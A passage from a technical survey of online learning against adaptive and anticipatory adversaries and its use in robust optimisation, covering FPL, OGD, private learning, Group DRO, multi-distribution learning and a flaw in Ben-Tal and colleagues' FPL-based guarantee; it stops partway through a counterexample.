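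Giving a weak learner gradients taken at its own actions can make it fail even when the adversary is oblivious. Let K be the interval from −1 to 1 and let the loss be x² in every round. Given the gradients 2xₜ, FPL always plays −1 or 1, so it loses 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, while always playing 0 loses nothing. FPL's bound for linear losses does not apply because the slope always has the same sign as the action FPL has just drawn. OGD is deterministic, so its bound still holds.

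Pedramfar and Aggarwal (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing Meta-algorithms in Online Convex Optimization*, turn Zinkevich's observation into a general theorem. If a learner uses exact gradients at the points it plays and has a regret bound for linear losses against "fully adaptive" adversaries, it has a comparable bound for convex losses. A fully adaptive adversary chooses fₜ as a function of x₁, …, xₜ, including the current action, so this report calls it anticipatory. A similar theorem extends regret bounds from quadratic losses to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.

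They also show that a learner that works with exact gradients against fully adaptive adversaries can use noisy gradients against oblivious ones. The bound for linear losses holds for whatever noisy gradients ĝₜ arrive:

Σₜ ĝₜ·(xₜ − x) ≤ B for every x

If the noise has mean zero and x is fixed in advance, taking expectations gives the same bound for the true gradients. An oblivious adversary chooses the losses in advance, which also fixes the best action in hindsight, so x can be that action. An adaptive adversary could react to the noise, and the best action would then depend on it.

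Noisy gradients are enough even for bandit learning. The learner plays a point a small random step from its intended one, then multiplies the observed loss by the step's direction and a scaling factor. The result is, on average, the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. The estimates are much less noisy if the learner can query the exact loss at two points per round. With two such queries, Pedramfar and Aggarwal achieve regret of order log T for strongly convex losses. For convex losses, they achieve order √T even when they measure regret over the worst interval of rounds.

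*Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (2026) applies the reduction to some non-convex losses. Each loss must have a vector that can replace the gradient in a weaker version of Zinkevich's inequality, where the comparison loss is multiplied by a factor α. A bound for linear losses then gives a bound on α-regret, which compares the learner's total loss with α times that of the best fixed action. The paper requires the learner for linear losses to be deterministic because the vector it receives may depend on the action it has just played.

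### When adaptive adversaries are strictly harder

Some learners cannot draw fresh randomness in every round and still meet their privacy requirement. An online algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing the losses in one round changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Privacy is called pure if δ is zero and approximate otherwise. Every action the learner draws from current data may reveal a little about those data, so drawing more often uses more of the privacy budget set by ε and δ.

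*Private Online Prediction from Experts* shows that a learner with approximate privacy can achieve regret of order √(T ln N) + T^(1/3) ln N/ε against oblivious adversaries, up to logarithmic factors. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and ε = 1, the terms are about 152 and 50, so privacy adds about a third to the bound. The paper's lower bounds show that private learners cannot do as well against adaptive adversaries, although the two kinds of adversary are equivalent without privacy. Reaching regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries requires approximate rather than pure privacy.

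The T-copies construction cannot close this gap, because its learner publishes the output of 10,000 different copies that have each seen the data, and the privacy losses add up. Under the standard composition theorem, each copy must have an ε of about 0.0013 to keep the overall ε at 1 with δ = 10⁻¹². The privacy term in the regret bound then rises from 50 to about 38,000, which is more than the number of rounds.

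*Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) finds a sharper separation for dynamic regret, where the learner competes with a sequence of experts that changes up to S times. If ε is at most √(S/T), adaptive adversaries can force linear dynamic regret on any private learner, but sublinear regret is still possible against oblivious ones. For S = 100 and T = 10,000, this threshold is 0.1.

*Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses* (2026) proves a lower bound for adaptive adversaries even when one expert has zero loss. The proof uses the real losses only with probability q, which weakens the learner's dependence on the data and reduces the privacy parameter from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), or about 0.017 for ε = 1 and q = 0.01.

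Adaptive adversaries can also gain an advantage by reacting to random data. Step 2 of the argument needs a bound for every fixed sequence, but many guarantees for random data hold only on average over nature's draws. The coupling for smoothed adversaries avoids this problem because it places the adaptive sequence inside a larger independent sample. No such method can work for the tree problem of Blanchard and Kpotufe, because an adaptive adversary can force linear regret there and an oblivious one cannot.

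A similar gap exists in distribution learning, where the learner estimates an unknown distribution from a sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an adversary that may add points amounting to a fraction η of the sample. An oblivious adversary can only change the distribution from which the points come, while an adaptive one sees the sample before adding points. Earlier work showed that every class of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable with oblivious additions, up to an error proportional to η. Lechner and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails with adaptive additions for a class taken from that earlier work, however large the sample.

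The adversary in the proof makes samples from one distribution look like samples from a distant one by adding the points that a deletion-only adversary would have removed from the distant distribution's sample. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must be badly wrong in one of them.

The counterexample by Lechner and colleagues is compatible with a general conversion by Guy Blanc and co-authors. In that conversion, the learner collects a larger data set than it needs and uses only a random part of it, so the adversary cannot know in advance which points will matter. Lechner and colleagues explain that the size of the larger data set grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Their counterexample has no limit on that number, so no finite data set is large enough.

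### Adversaries in competitive analysis

Competitive analysis studies online algorithms that serve requests, such as a cache that must decide which page to remove when a new one comes in. The algorithm sees each request before responding to it. It is c-competitive if its expected cost is at most c times the adversary's, plus a constant. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in On-Line Algorithms*, distinguish three adversaries:

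- The oblivious adversary fixes all its requests in advance and pays the lowest possible cost of serving them.
- The adaptive-online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier responses, and has to serve the request itself before seeing the next response.
- The adaptive-offline adversary chooses requests in the same way, but pays the lowest possible cost of serving the whole sequence in hindsight.

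"Offline" describes only how the adversary's own cost is calculated. The adaptive-offline adversary still makes each request before the algorithm draws its response, so in this report's terms it is adaptive, not anticipatory.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomised algorithm is c-competitive against adaptive-offline adversaries, then some deterministic algorithm is also c-competitive. They also prove that if an algorithm is c-competitive against adaptive-online adversaries, and some algorithm is d-competitive against oblivious ones, then the first algorithm is cd-competitive against adaptive-offline adversaries.

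The best deterministic algorithm for a cache that holds 100 pages has a competitive ratio of 100, but a randomised algorithm achieves about 10.4 against oblivious adversaries. The first theorem implies that no randomised algorithm has a ratio below 100 against adaptive-offline adversaries, and the second implies that none has a ratio below about 9.6 against adaptive-online adversaries.

The first theorem is consistent with the success of Hedge, which does much better against adaptive adversaries than any deterministic learner with the same finite list of actions, because the order of moves is different. A caching algorithm receives each request before it responds, so each side moves after seeing the other's last move. Hedge has to act before it sees the losses, and the adversary has to choose them without seeing Hedge's draw.

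This second restriction disappears against an anticipatory adversary, and the same reasoning applies to online learning. Consider a game of T rounds in which the learner wins if its regret is at most R. Since the adversary sees each action before it moves, one side must have a strategy that always wins. If the adversary had such a strategy, it would also beat every randomised learner, whatever the learner drew. So if a randomised learner can keep its regret to at most R with positive probability against every anticipatory adversary, some deterministic learner can do so with certainty, although it may be much harder to compute.

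## Robust optimisation with two learners

In imaginary play, a randomised learner such as FPL may fail if its opponent sees its current draw. In Pokutta and Xu's main algorithm, both learners move at the same time, so neither faces an anticipatory adversary.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The problem is to minimise over x in X the maximum over u in U of f(x, u), where X is a convex set and f is convex in x for every u. Each round has three steps:

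1. The decision learner computes xₜ from the earlier moves x₁, u₁, …, xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁ and, if it is randomised, a fresh draw.
2. The noise learner computes uₜ from the same earlier moves and a fresh draw of its own.
3. Both learners see xₜ and uₜ.

After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the average decision x̄.

Suppose that each learner has a regret bound against adaptive adversaries, R_x for the decision learner and R_u for the noise learner, and that each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The noise learner maximises, so its regret is the total for the best fixed u minus the total it achieved. Theorem 4.4 of Pokutta and Xu then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

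max over u of f(x̄, u) − min over x of max over u of f(x, u) ≤ (R_x + R_u)/T

The left side is the worst-case loss of x̄ minus that of the best robust decision. The proof has five steps:

1. The decision learner's bound is Σₜ f(xₜ, uₜ) − min over x of Σₜ f(x, uₜ) ≤ R_x.
2. The noise learner's bound is max over u of Σₜ f(xₜ, u) − Σₜ f(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ R_u.
3. Adding the two cancels the losses that occurred, leaving max over u of Σₜ f(xₜ, u) − min over x of Σₜ f(x, uₜ) ≤ R_x + R_u.
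4. Since f is convex in x, the loss at the average decision is at most the average loss, so T f(x̄, u) ≤ Σₜ f(xₜ, u) for every u. The first term in step 3 is therefore at least T times the worst-case loss of x̄.
5. For any x, each f(x, uₜ) is at most the worst-case loss of x. The subtracted term in step 3 is therefore at most T times the lowest worst-case loss. Dividing by T gives the theorem.

The farmer who needs 10 units of protein can use this method without a solver for second-order cone programmes. His two feeds have protein contents anywhere in a disc of radius 0.4 around (1, 1), and the cheapest safe plan costs 32.8. He fixes that budget, and both learners use OGD on the shortfall 10 − a₁x₁ − a₂x₂. The affordable plans form a triangle of diameter 19.7, and the decision learner's gradients have length at most 1.81, so R_x is at most 35.8√T. The disc has diameter 0.8, and the noise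 learner's gradients have length at most 16.4, so R_u is at most 13.1√T. After 10,000 rounds, the average plan is at most about 0.5 units short in the worst case. Buying about 5% more of both feeds makes it safe and raises the cost to about 34.5.

### Why two weak learners are enough

The noise learner computes uₜ from the earlier moves, without seeing xₜ, so uₜ can depend on the decision learner's earlier random draws but not on the draw used for xₜ. The noise learner is therefore an adaptive adversary for the decision learner, and vice versa. Both can use FPL or sampled Hedge.

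An implementation can easily lose this property. Some game-solving programs update the players alternately, so the second player sees the first player's newest move. The guarantee then requires the first player to be a strong learner.

### Only the decision side has to be convex

The proof never averages the noise learner's moves, so it needs no assumption about the shape of U or about f as a function of u. For example, suppose x and u are both between −1 and 1 and the loss is (x − u)², which is convex in u, not concave. The best robust decision is 0, with a worst-case loss of 1.

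For any sequence of decisions, the best fixed u is either −1 or 1, so the noise learner can run sampled Hedge on those two values. Since the losses range from 0 to 4, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 666. The decision learner can use OGD, with regret of at most 800. The expected worst-case loss of x̄ is therefore at most 1.147, so its expected distance from the best decision is at most about 0.07.

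The theorem does not require concavity, but it still assumes that a noise learner with low regret exists, so it does not make every problem solvable. Pokutta and Xu warn that this assumption may fail if f is the maximum of several functions. Even if each function is concave in u, their maximum may not be, and finding the worst u may then be intractable.

### Freund and Schapire's zero-sum games

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that no-regret learning can solve zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain. The standard example is a bilinear loss xᵀAu, with A a matrix and x and u probability distributions over the players' actions. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, give the exact relationship between regret and the quality of the average moves x̄ and ū:

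max over u of x̄ᵀAu − min over x of xᵀAū = (regret of x + regret of u)/T

The regrets here are the actual regrets, not upper bounds on them. The left side is the duality gap, which is zero only if both x̄ and ū are optimal. The gap cannot be negative, so the sum of the regrets cannot be negative either, although one player's regret may be.

Freund and Schapire's technique also works when only one player is a learner and the other plays a best response. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) describes this version. If the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's, each player's average choice falls short of optimal by at most the learner's average regret.

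If the loss is not concave in u, only the decision player's average is useful. In the game with loss (x − u)², the noise player chooses −1 and 1 about equally often, so its average is near 0, which causes no loss against x = 0. The order of moves also matters. If the decision player commits to x first, the noise player can force a loss of at least 1, but if the noise player commits to a single u first, the decision player can match it and lose nothing. Both orders have the same value in Freund and Schapire's setting, where an equilibrium exists. Robust optimisation needs only the case where x is chosen first.

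### Several constraints

A robust programme usually has several constraints fⁱ(x, uⁱ) ≤ 0, each with its own uncertain parameters. Pokutta and Xu give each constraint its own noise learner and add a learner that chooses weights λ¹, …, λⁿ, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The problem becomes

minimise over x the maximum over λ and u¹, …, uⁿ of Σᵢ λⁱ fⁱ(x, uⁱ)

For a fixed x, the worst choice of λ puts all the weight on the most violated constraint. A solution with a value of zero or less therefore satisfies every constraint.

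In each round, the decision learner, the noise learners and the weight learner all move at once, using only earlier moves. Together, the noise learners and the weight learner act as a single opponent with regret of at most R_λ plus the largest of the noise learners' regret bounds. The proof compares their play with fixed parameters and weights in two stages. With the weights fixed at λ, switching to the best fixed parameters gains at most Σᵢ λⁱ R_uⁱ. This is a weighted average of the noise learners' bounds, so it is no more than the largest of them. Switching from the weights played to λ gains at most R_λ. The error of x̄ is therefore at most

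(R_x + maxᵢ R_uⁱ + R_λ)/T

with probability at least 1 − (n + 2)δ. Adding constraints costs little. If the constraint values span a range of length 1, a weight learner that plays Hedge's weights has regret of at most 526 for 1,000 constraints over 10,000 rounds, or 0.053 per round. For ten constraints, the figure is 0.03.

If every fⁱ is linear in x and in uⁱ, as in a robust linear programme, all the learners can use FPL. They then need only solvers that minimise linear functions over X and over each uncertainty set, and the uncertainty sets need not be convex.

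One could also leave out the weight learner and use the most violated constraint directly, with

F(x, u) = maxᵢ fⁱ(x, uⁱ)

But low regret on each constraint does not imply low regret on F. In Pokutta and Xu's counterexample, x has two coordinates, each independently −1 or 1 with equal probability in every round. The constraint functions are f¹ = ½|x¹ − u¹| and f² = ½|x² − u²|, and both noise learners always play 0, so each function equals ½ in every round. Any other fixed choice also gives ½ on average, so neither noise learner has more than order √T regret. Their total on F is T/2. But if both had always played 1, F would have been 1 unless both coordinates of x were 1, for an expected total of 3T/4. Their regret on F is therefore about T/4.

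This does no harm if the algorithm outputs the average decision. In the example, x̄ is close to (0, 0), where F is at most about ½ for any choice of parameters. This is no more than the noise learners got per round by playing 0. Violations that alternate between the two constraints average out in each constraint separately. Pokutta and Xu therefore prove directly that the error of x̄ is at most (R_x + maxᵢ R_uⁱ)/T. The decision learner must now handle F, which is generally not linear even if every fⁱ is. This rules out FPL, but OGD still works, using the gradient of the constraint with the highest value.

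### Routes, decision processes and flows

Pokutta and Xu apply the method to routing in an unreliable network. The decision player chooses a route between two nodes, and the noise player removes up to K edges without disconnecting the network. Using a removed edge costs M, which is much more than any ordinary edge costs. Both players use FPL. The decision learner finds a shortest path for the past costs plus random noise. The noise learner needs a solver that finds the most damaging set of edges for given weights, which may require integer programming. If finding that set is NP-hard, there can be no tractable robust counterpart, but integer programming software may still solve the instances that come up.

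The average of several routes is a set of probabilities for choosing among them, so this solution has to stay random. It is valid if the edges fail without regard to the route drawn that day. To come within ε of the best fixed route's worst-case cost, the method needs a number of rounds of order

M²(|V|³ + K³)(ln|E| + ln(1/2δ))/ε²

for |V| nodes and |E| edges. With 50 nodes, 200 edges, K = 5, M = 10, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 11 billion, ignoring the constant factor.

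Another application is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, and each action brings a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected discounted total reward is Σ r(s, a)x(s, a), which is linear in x and in the rewards r. If only the rewards are uncertain, the decision player chooses x to minimise the negative of this total, and the noise player chooses r.

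If the rewards can be anywhere within a fixed distance of their estimates, the robust counterpart is a second-order cone programme with a constraint for every state and action. Pokutta and Xu use FPL for the decision player instead. In each round, it solves an ordinary decision process with known rewards, for which there are fast standard methods. The noise player uses OGD, and its gradient is simply xₜ. At the end, the agent's probability of choosing action a in state s is x̄(s, a) divided by the sum of x̄(s, ·). The error is of order

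(M/√T) × [√(ln(|S||A|) + ln(1/δ))/(1 − γ)^(3/2) + D/(1 − γ)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, D is the diameter of the uncertainty set, and M is at most the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. Going from a thousand to a million state–action pairs raises the first term by at most 41%. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply it by about 316, which would take 100,000 times as many rounds to offset.

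The problem is harder if the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the total reward is then not convex for either player. Guha (2023), in *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics*, has one player choose policies and another choose transition probabilities, and obtains an error of order 1/√T for any convex uncertainty set. In each round, the environment player sees the current policy before it moves. Guha proposes FPL as one of the learners for the policy player, but an environment that sees the policy FPL has drawn is anticipatory, so FPL's usual guarantee against adaptive adversaries does not cover this combination.

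Pokutta and Xu also ran two FPL learners on random networks of 50 to 1,000 nodes. The task was to send one unit of flow between two nodes at the lowest cost, while the noise player raised the cost of edges to represent congestion. The flow can split, so the average of several flows is also a valid flow. Runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 rounds, at 0.2 to 1 second per round on a laptop. Pokutta and Xu computed the exact robust optimum beforehand and found that the gap to it closed much faster than their worst-case bound implies. The results were similar whether the noise player chose from an ellipsoid or had a fixed total of congestion to spread. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since they show only plots for a few instances and do not compare the method with other algorithms.

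### The worst case over groups of data

A model with low average loss may still do badly on a small group. Suppose a model makes the same prediction for everyone, and the correct value is 0 for 95% of people and 1 for the rest. Under squared error, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.05, which gives the small group a loss of about 0.90. Predicting 0.5 gives both groups a loss of 0.25.

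Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, looks for the model with the lowest loss on its worst group:

minimise over w the maximum over q of Σᵢ qᵢRᵢ(w)

where Rᵢ(w) is the average loss on group i and the weights q are non-negative and sum to 1. Shiori Sagawa and co-authors applied it to neural networks in 2020. It is the same problem as with several constraints, but the only uncertainty is in the weights. The model can learn by OGD and the weights by Hedge. In the example with two groups, the regret bounds over 10,000 rounds are 200 and 167, so the average prediction has a worst-group loss of at most 0.287.

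For large data sets, computing every group's average loss in each round is too slow. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) points out that the model needs only one example per round, from a group drawn with probabilities q. On average, the gradient on that example equals the gradient of the q-weighted loss. But later values of q may depend on the sampling noise, so the best fixed model in hindsight may too.

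A standard argument handles this with a hypothetical second copy of OGD whose losses are the noise. OGD has low regret on every sequence, so even a model chosen in hindsight can gain at most order √T more from the noise than this copy does. The copy and the real learner both move before each round's noise appears, so the noise adds zero to either one's loss on average. The noise therefore adds at most order √T to the regret bound, even if the weights depend on it.

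Recent work applies the same game to training language models and agents. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), one player trains a language model and the other puts more weight on groups of prompts with high loss. The proof that the average solves the min-max problem assumes that each group's loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of real language models. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026), one player weights the tasks and is penalised for moving away from equal weights, which stops the training from concentrating on a single task. The proof again bounds each player's regret separately and combines the bounds.

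### How many examples several distributions require

Group DRO normally starts from a fixed data set. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can draw examples from any of k distributions, and the goal is a low error on the worst of them. The question is how many examples the learner needs in total.

The game helps because the two players' sample requirements add up instead of multiplying. Suppose there are N classifiers. One player runs Hedge on them. It needs only one labelled example per round from the distribution the other player has drawn, because that example gives the loss of every classifier. Its average regret falls to ε after about 4 ln N/ε² rounds. The other player draws one of the k distributions each round and can use the current classifier's loss on an example from it as bandit feedback. With a bandit algorithm that has an Exp3-type bound against adaptive adversaries, it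 needs about 2k ln k/ε² rounds. The number of examples therefore grows as (ln N + k ln k)/ε², compared with k ln N/ε² for learning each distribution separately.

For infinite sets of classifiers, the VC dimension d replaces ln N. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) traces how the known bounds developed. The 2017 paper that introduced the problem showed that order (d + k)/ε examples are enough if some classifier is always right. In 2022, Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao let online learners play each other and proved a bound of order dk/ε + (d + k)/ε² without that assumption. Two papers from 2024 removed the dk/ε term, leaving a bound that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, the bound fell from 160,000 to 60,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning each distribution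 separately takes about two million examples.

Hanashiro and colleagues study a case in between, in which one classifier is the best possible everywhere but some labels are wrong at random. For a single distribution, this kind of noise is mild, and order d/ε examples are still enough if the error rate is a constant below one half. They prove that k distributions need at least order

d/ε + k min(1/ε², d/ε)

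examples, even if every label is wrong with a known probability of 1/4. With d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is 600,000, whereas (d + k)/ε would be 105,000. If d is less than 1/ε, the learner does no better than by learning each distribution separately.

The extra examples are needed to check the classifiers. The algorithm by Hanashiro and colleagues trains a classifier on an equal mixture of the distributions it has not yet learned. If the average excess error on the mixture is at most ε, no more than half of those distributions can have an excess error of 2ε or more. The algorithm tests the classifier on each distribution, sets aside those where it does well, and repeats with the rest. Fifty distributions take about six rounds. Without noise, a single mistake shows that a classifier is imperfect, so order 1/ε examples are enough for a test. With noise, the test has to distinguish an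 error rate of, for example, 0.25 from 0.26, which takes order 1/ε² examples. By the lower bound, no algorithm can avoid needing these extra examples, except by learning the distributions separately.

If the learner has to match the best possible error on each distribution without knowing that error, the lower bound rises by k√d/ε, or about 158,000 in the example.

Each repetition must wait for the previous one's results, which may be a problem if collecting data is slow. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) bounds the number of examples needed when the learner can revise its sampling plan only a limited number of times. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), Chicheng Zhang considers learners that see the inputs and choose which labels to request. If the best classifier has a worst-case error of ν, a learner that must output a classifier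 from the original set cannot avoid a term of order kν/ε² in the number of labels. For k = 50, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, kν/ε² is 50,000.

### Gradient steps instead of solvers

In every round, the FPL learners in these applications call a solver, and the method of Ben-Tal and colleagues solves the whole nominal problem. The farmer's two OGD learners only multiply a few numbers and project one point onto a triangle and another onto a disc. Such methods, which use only function values and gradients, are called first-order methods. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016) develop this approach for robust convex problems in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*.

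First-order methods work best when projections are easy to compute, as they are for balls, boxes and probability distributions. Projecting onto the set of weighted averages of routes through a network requires solving a quadratic flow problem, whereas an FPL learner only has to find a shortest path. For routing, calling a shortest-path solver in every round may therefore be quicker than using a first-order method.

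### Faster convergence with optimistic updates

With two OGD learners, the error bound shrinks as 1/√T, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. In imaginary play, the program controls both sides, so each learner can try to predict what the other will do next. Optimistic methods use such predictions and can reduce the error to order 1/T. If both bounds have a constant of 1, an error of 0.01 takes 100 rounds instead of 10,000.

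Mirror Prox, which Arkadi Nemirovski introduced in 2004, makes the prediction by taking a trial step. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses it for a version of Group DRO:

1. Both players take an ordinary gradient step to a trial point.
2. They compute new gradients at the trial point.
3. They return to where they started and take the actual step with the new gradients.

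Orabona's game with loss (x − 5)(u − 5) shows the difference. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the limits on x and u, simultaneous gradient steps multiply the distance to the solution by √1.01 in each round, so the distance grows about 145-fold over 1,000 rounds. Mirror Prox multiplies it by √0.9901 in each round, so less than 1% of the original distance remains after 1,000 rounds. With Mirror Prox, therefore, both the players' current moves and their averages converge.

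Other optimistic learners save the second gradient computation by using the last gradient as the prediction. Their regret satisfies a bound of the form

Regret ≤ α + β Σₜ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² − γ Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

where gₜ is the gradient in round t and α, β and γ are positive constants. The learner has more regret if its gradients change a lot, and less if it moves a lot itself. In a bilinear game, a player's gradient changes only when its opponent moves. Suppose it changes by at most L times the length of that move. If βL² ≤ γ, the positive sum in each player's bound is no larger than the negative sum in its opponent's, and adding the two bounds leaves at most 2α. The sum of the regrets then stays below a constant however long the game lasts, so the duality gap is at most 2α/T. A small enough step size meets the condition, but it also increases α.

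The faster rate does not contradict the lower bound of order √T for regret, because that bound allows the losses to change abruptly in every round. This means the faster rate is not available against every real opponent. It also requires learners that move gradually, whereas FPL jumps between corners of its set, so its last move may be a poor guide to its next one. Random sampling of data causes a similar problem, and a faster optimisation method cannot reduce the number of examples needed below the statistical lower bounds.

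The fastest methods for large games such as poker have long had weaker guarantees. They use regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, counting negative regret as zero. If three actions have regrets of 30, 10 and −20, it plays them with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Regret matching has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the losses by 100 doesn't change these probabilities. The leading variant also predicts the next losses, but its error can shrink as slowly as 1/√T, even in a game with three actions per player.

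Zhang and colleagues explain this by the length of the vector of regrets, which acts as the inverse of the step size. In the leading variant, this length can shrink, so the player may take larger steps and its opponent can no longer predict its moves. Their own variant shifts the predicted regrets in each round so that the length never decreases. Its average moves have an error of order 1/T after T rounds, and it still has no step size to tune. In experiments on benchmark games, it did as well as the leading variant or better. An optimistic version of gradient descent, which adjusts its step size to its past prediction errors, did about as well in most of the games.

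## Robust optimisation with one learner and a best-responding solver

Ben-Tal and colleagues use a learner only for the noise and replace the decision learner with a solver for the nominal problem. In round t, the learner picks parameters uₜ, and the solver returns a decision xₜ that works for those parameters. This is useful when a fast solver already exists. Network flow problems, for example, have specialised algorithms that are much faster than general linear programming, but their robust counterparts lose the network structure, even when they are still linear programmes. The drawback is that xₜ depends on uₜ, which makes the solver an anticipatory adversary to a randomised noise learner. With two learners, neither side's move depends on the other's move in the same round.

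### Gradient steps for the noise

Each constraint has the form f(x, u) ≤ 0, where f is convex in x, and must hold for every u in U. Given one u for each constraint, the solver either returns an x in X that violates no constraint by more than ε, or reports that no x in X satisfies them all exactly.

Algorithm 1 of Ben-Tal and colleagues uses OGD for the noise. It requires U to be convex and f to be concave in u.

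1. For each constraint, start at any u₁ in U.
2. In round t, call the solver with the current parameters. If it finds no solution, stop and report that the robust problem is infeasible.
3. Otherwise, move each constraint's parameters a step η along the gradient of f(xₜ, u) at uₜ, and project back onto U.
4. After T rounds, return the average decision x̄.

Let D be the diameter of U and G the largest length of a gradient in u. With η = D/(G√T) and T = G²D²/ε², rounded up, x̄ violates no constraint by more than 2ε for any u in U. The proof is short:

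1. If the solver finds no solution for some parameters in U, no decision can work for all of U, so the report of infeasibility is correct.
2. Otherwise, f(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ ε in every round, so the average of these values is at most ε.
3. OGD has regret of at most GD√T, or at most ε a round. For every fixed u, the average of f(xₜ, u) is therefore at most 2ε.
4. Since f is convex in x, f(x̄, u) is at most that average.

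OGD is deterministic, so its regret bound still holds in step 3 even though the solver receives uₜ before it moves. Each constraint has its own OGD learner, so the number of solver calls does not depend on the number of constraints.

In the farmer's problem with a budget of 32.8, the average plan after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.13 units of protein short with an exact solver, compared with 0.5 with two OGD learners. The solver has no regret, so only the noise learner's regret contributes to the bound.

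For a robust linear programme, Ben-Tal and colleagues write each constraint as (a + Pu)·x ≤ b, where u can be anywhere in the unit ball and the matrix P sets the shape of the ellipsoid. They scale the problem so that x has length at most 1. The gradient in u is Pᵀx, so its length is at most σ, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P. With D = 2, the algorithm needs 4σ²/ε² calls. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 calls to a linear programming solver, however many variables there are.

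They also apply Algorithm 1 to semidefinite programmes in which the noise affects only constraints that are linear in the unknown matrix. The worst noise has a closed form that adds the length of a vector to each constraint, so the robust counterpart is still a semidefinite programme. They describe this as approximating an NP-hard problem, but the NP-hard cases have uncertainty inside a matrix inequality.

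Ben-Tal and colleagues find the best objective value by binary search. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* shows that this search is unnecessary if the solver can also minimise the objective. In each round, the nominal problem has weaker constraints than the robust one, so its optimal value is no higher. The objective value of each xₜ is therefore at most ε above that of the best robust decision, and if the objective is convex, the same bound holds for x̄.

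### Perturbed noise for non-convex sets

Algorithm 2 replaces OGD with FPL, so U need not be convex. It requires f to be linear in u, with f(x, u) = g(x)·u + h(x). It also requires a "pessimization oracle", a procedure that finds the worst u for a given x. FPL uses this oracle to choose u based on the past vectors g(xₜ) and fresh noise, and the nominal solver then responds to u.

This matters most for robust quadratic programmes, which Ben-Tal and colleagues call perhaps their strongest example. Here a constraint reads

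‖(A + u₁P₁ + … + u_K P_K)x‖² ≤ b·x + c

for every u in the unit ball. Multiplying out the left side gives

uᵀQu + 2r·u + s

where Q, r and s depend on x. This is convex in u, not concave, so Algorithm 1 doesn't apply. But the expression is linear in the pair (uuᵀ, u), which consists of all the products of two entries of u, together with u itself. The set of such pairs is not convex, but FPL does not need convexity. Maximising over it means maximising a quadratic function over a ball, which is a trust-region problem, and fast methods exist for those.

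The algorithm would solve a robust quadratic programme by alternating between a trust-region solver and an ordinary quadratic solver. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that quadratic solvers handle problems two to three orders of magnitude larger than semidefinite solvers can. They prove in Theorem 4 that, with high probability, the output violates no constraint by more than 4ε. For quadratic programmes, they bound the number of solver calls by order K²σ²ρ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where σ measures the noise and ρ the size of A.

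### The step that fails

Pokutta and Xu found that this guarantee is wrong. They refer to Theorem 2 of the journal version, *Oracle-based online robust optimization via online learning* (2015), which appears to be Theorem 4 of the 2014 version.

The mistake is in the proof of Lemma 5 in the 2014 version. Ben-Tal and colleagues recognise that the vectors g(xₜ) depend on FPL's own random draws, so the usual bound for fixed sequences is not enough. They point out that the distribution of uₜ depends only on x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and then apply Lemma 4.1 of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook. Leaving out the error of the approximate oracle, this gives their inequality (8):

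max over u of Σₜ g(xₜ)·u − Σₜ Eₜ[g(xₜ)·uₜ] ≤ 2√(DFGT)

Here Eₜ is the expected value given the noise drawn before round t. D, F and G bound the size of U, f and g, respectively.

The textbook's lemma allows xₜ to depend on earlier draws, but not on the current one. Let ūₜ be the mean of FPL's distribution in round t. The lemma bounds the same expression with g(xₜ)·ūₜ in place of Eₜ[g(xₜ)·uₜ]. If xₜ were independent of uₜ, the two would have the same expected value. But the solver chooses xₜ to satisfy the constraint for the uₜ that FPL has drawn, which tends to make g(xₜ)·uₜ smaller than g(xₜ)·ūₜ.

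One could also read Eₜ as averaging over uₜ while keeping xₜ fixed. Inequality (8) is then correct, but the next step fails. That step uses Azuma's inequality to replace the expected values with the actual ones, which requires g(xₜ)·(uₜ − ūₜ) to have mean zero given the past. It doesn't, because xₜ depends on uₜ.

### A three-cornered counterexample

Pokutta and Xu's counterexample has two triangles:

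- U has the corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1).
- X has the corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0).

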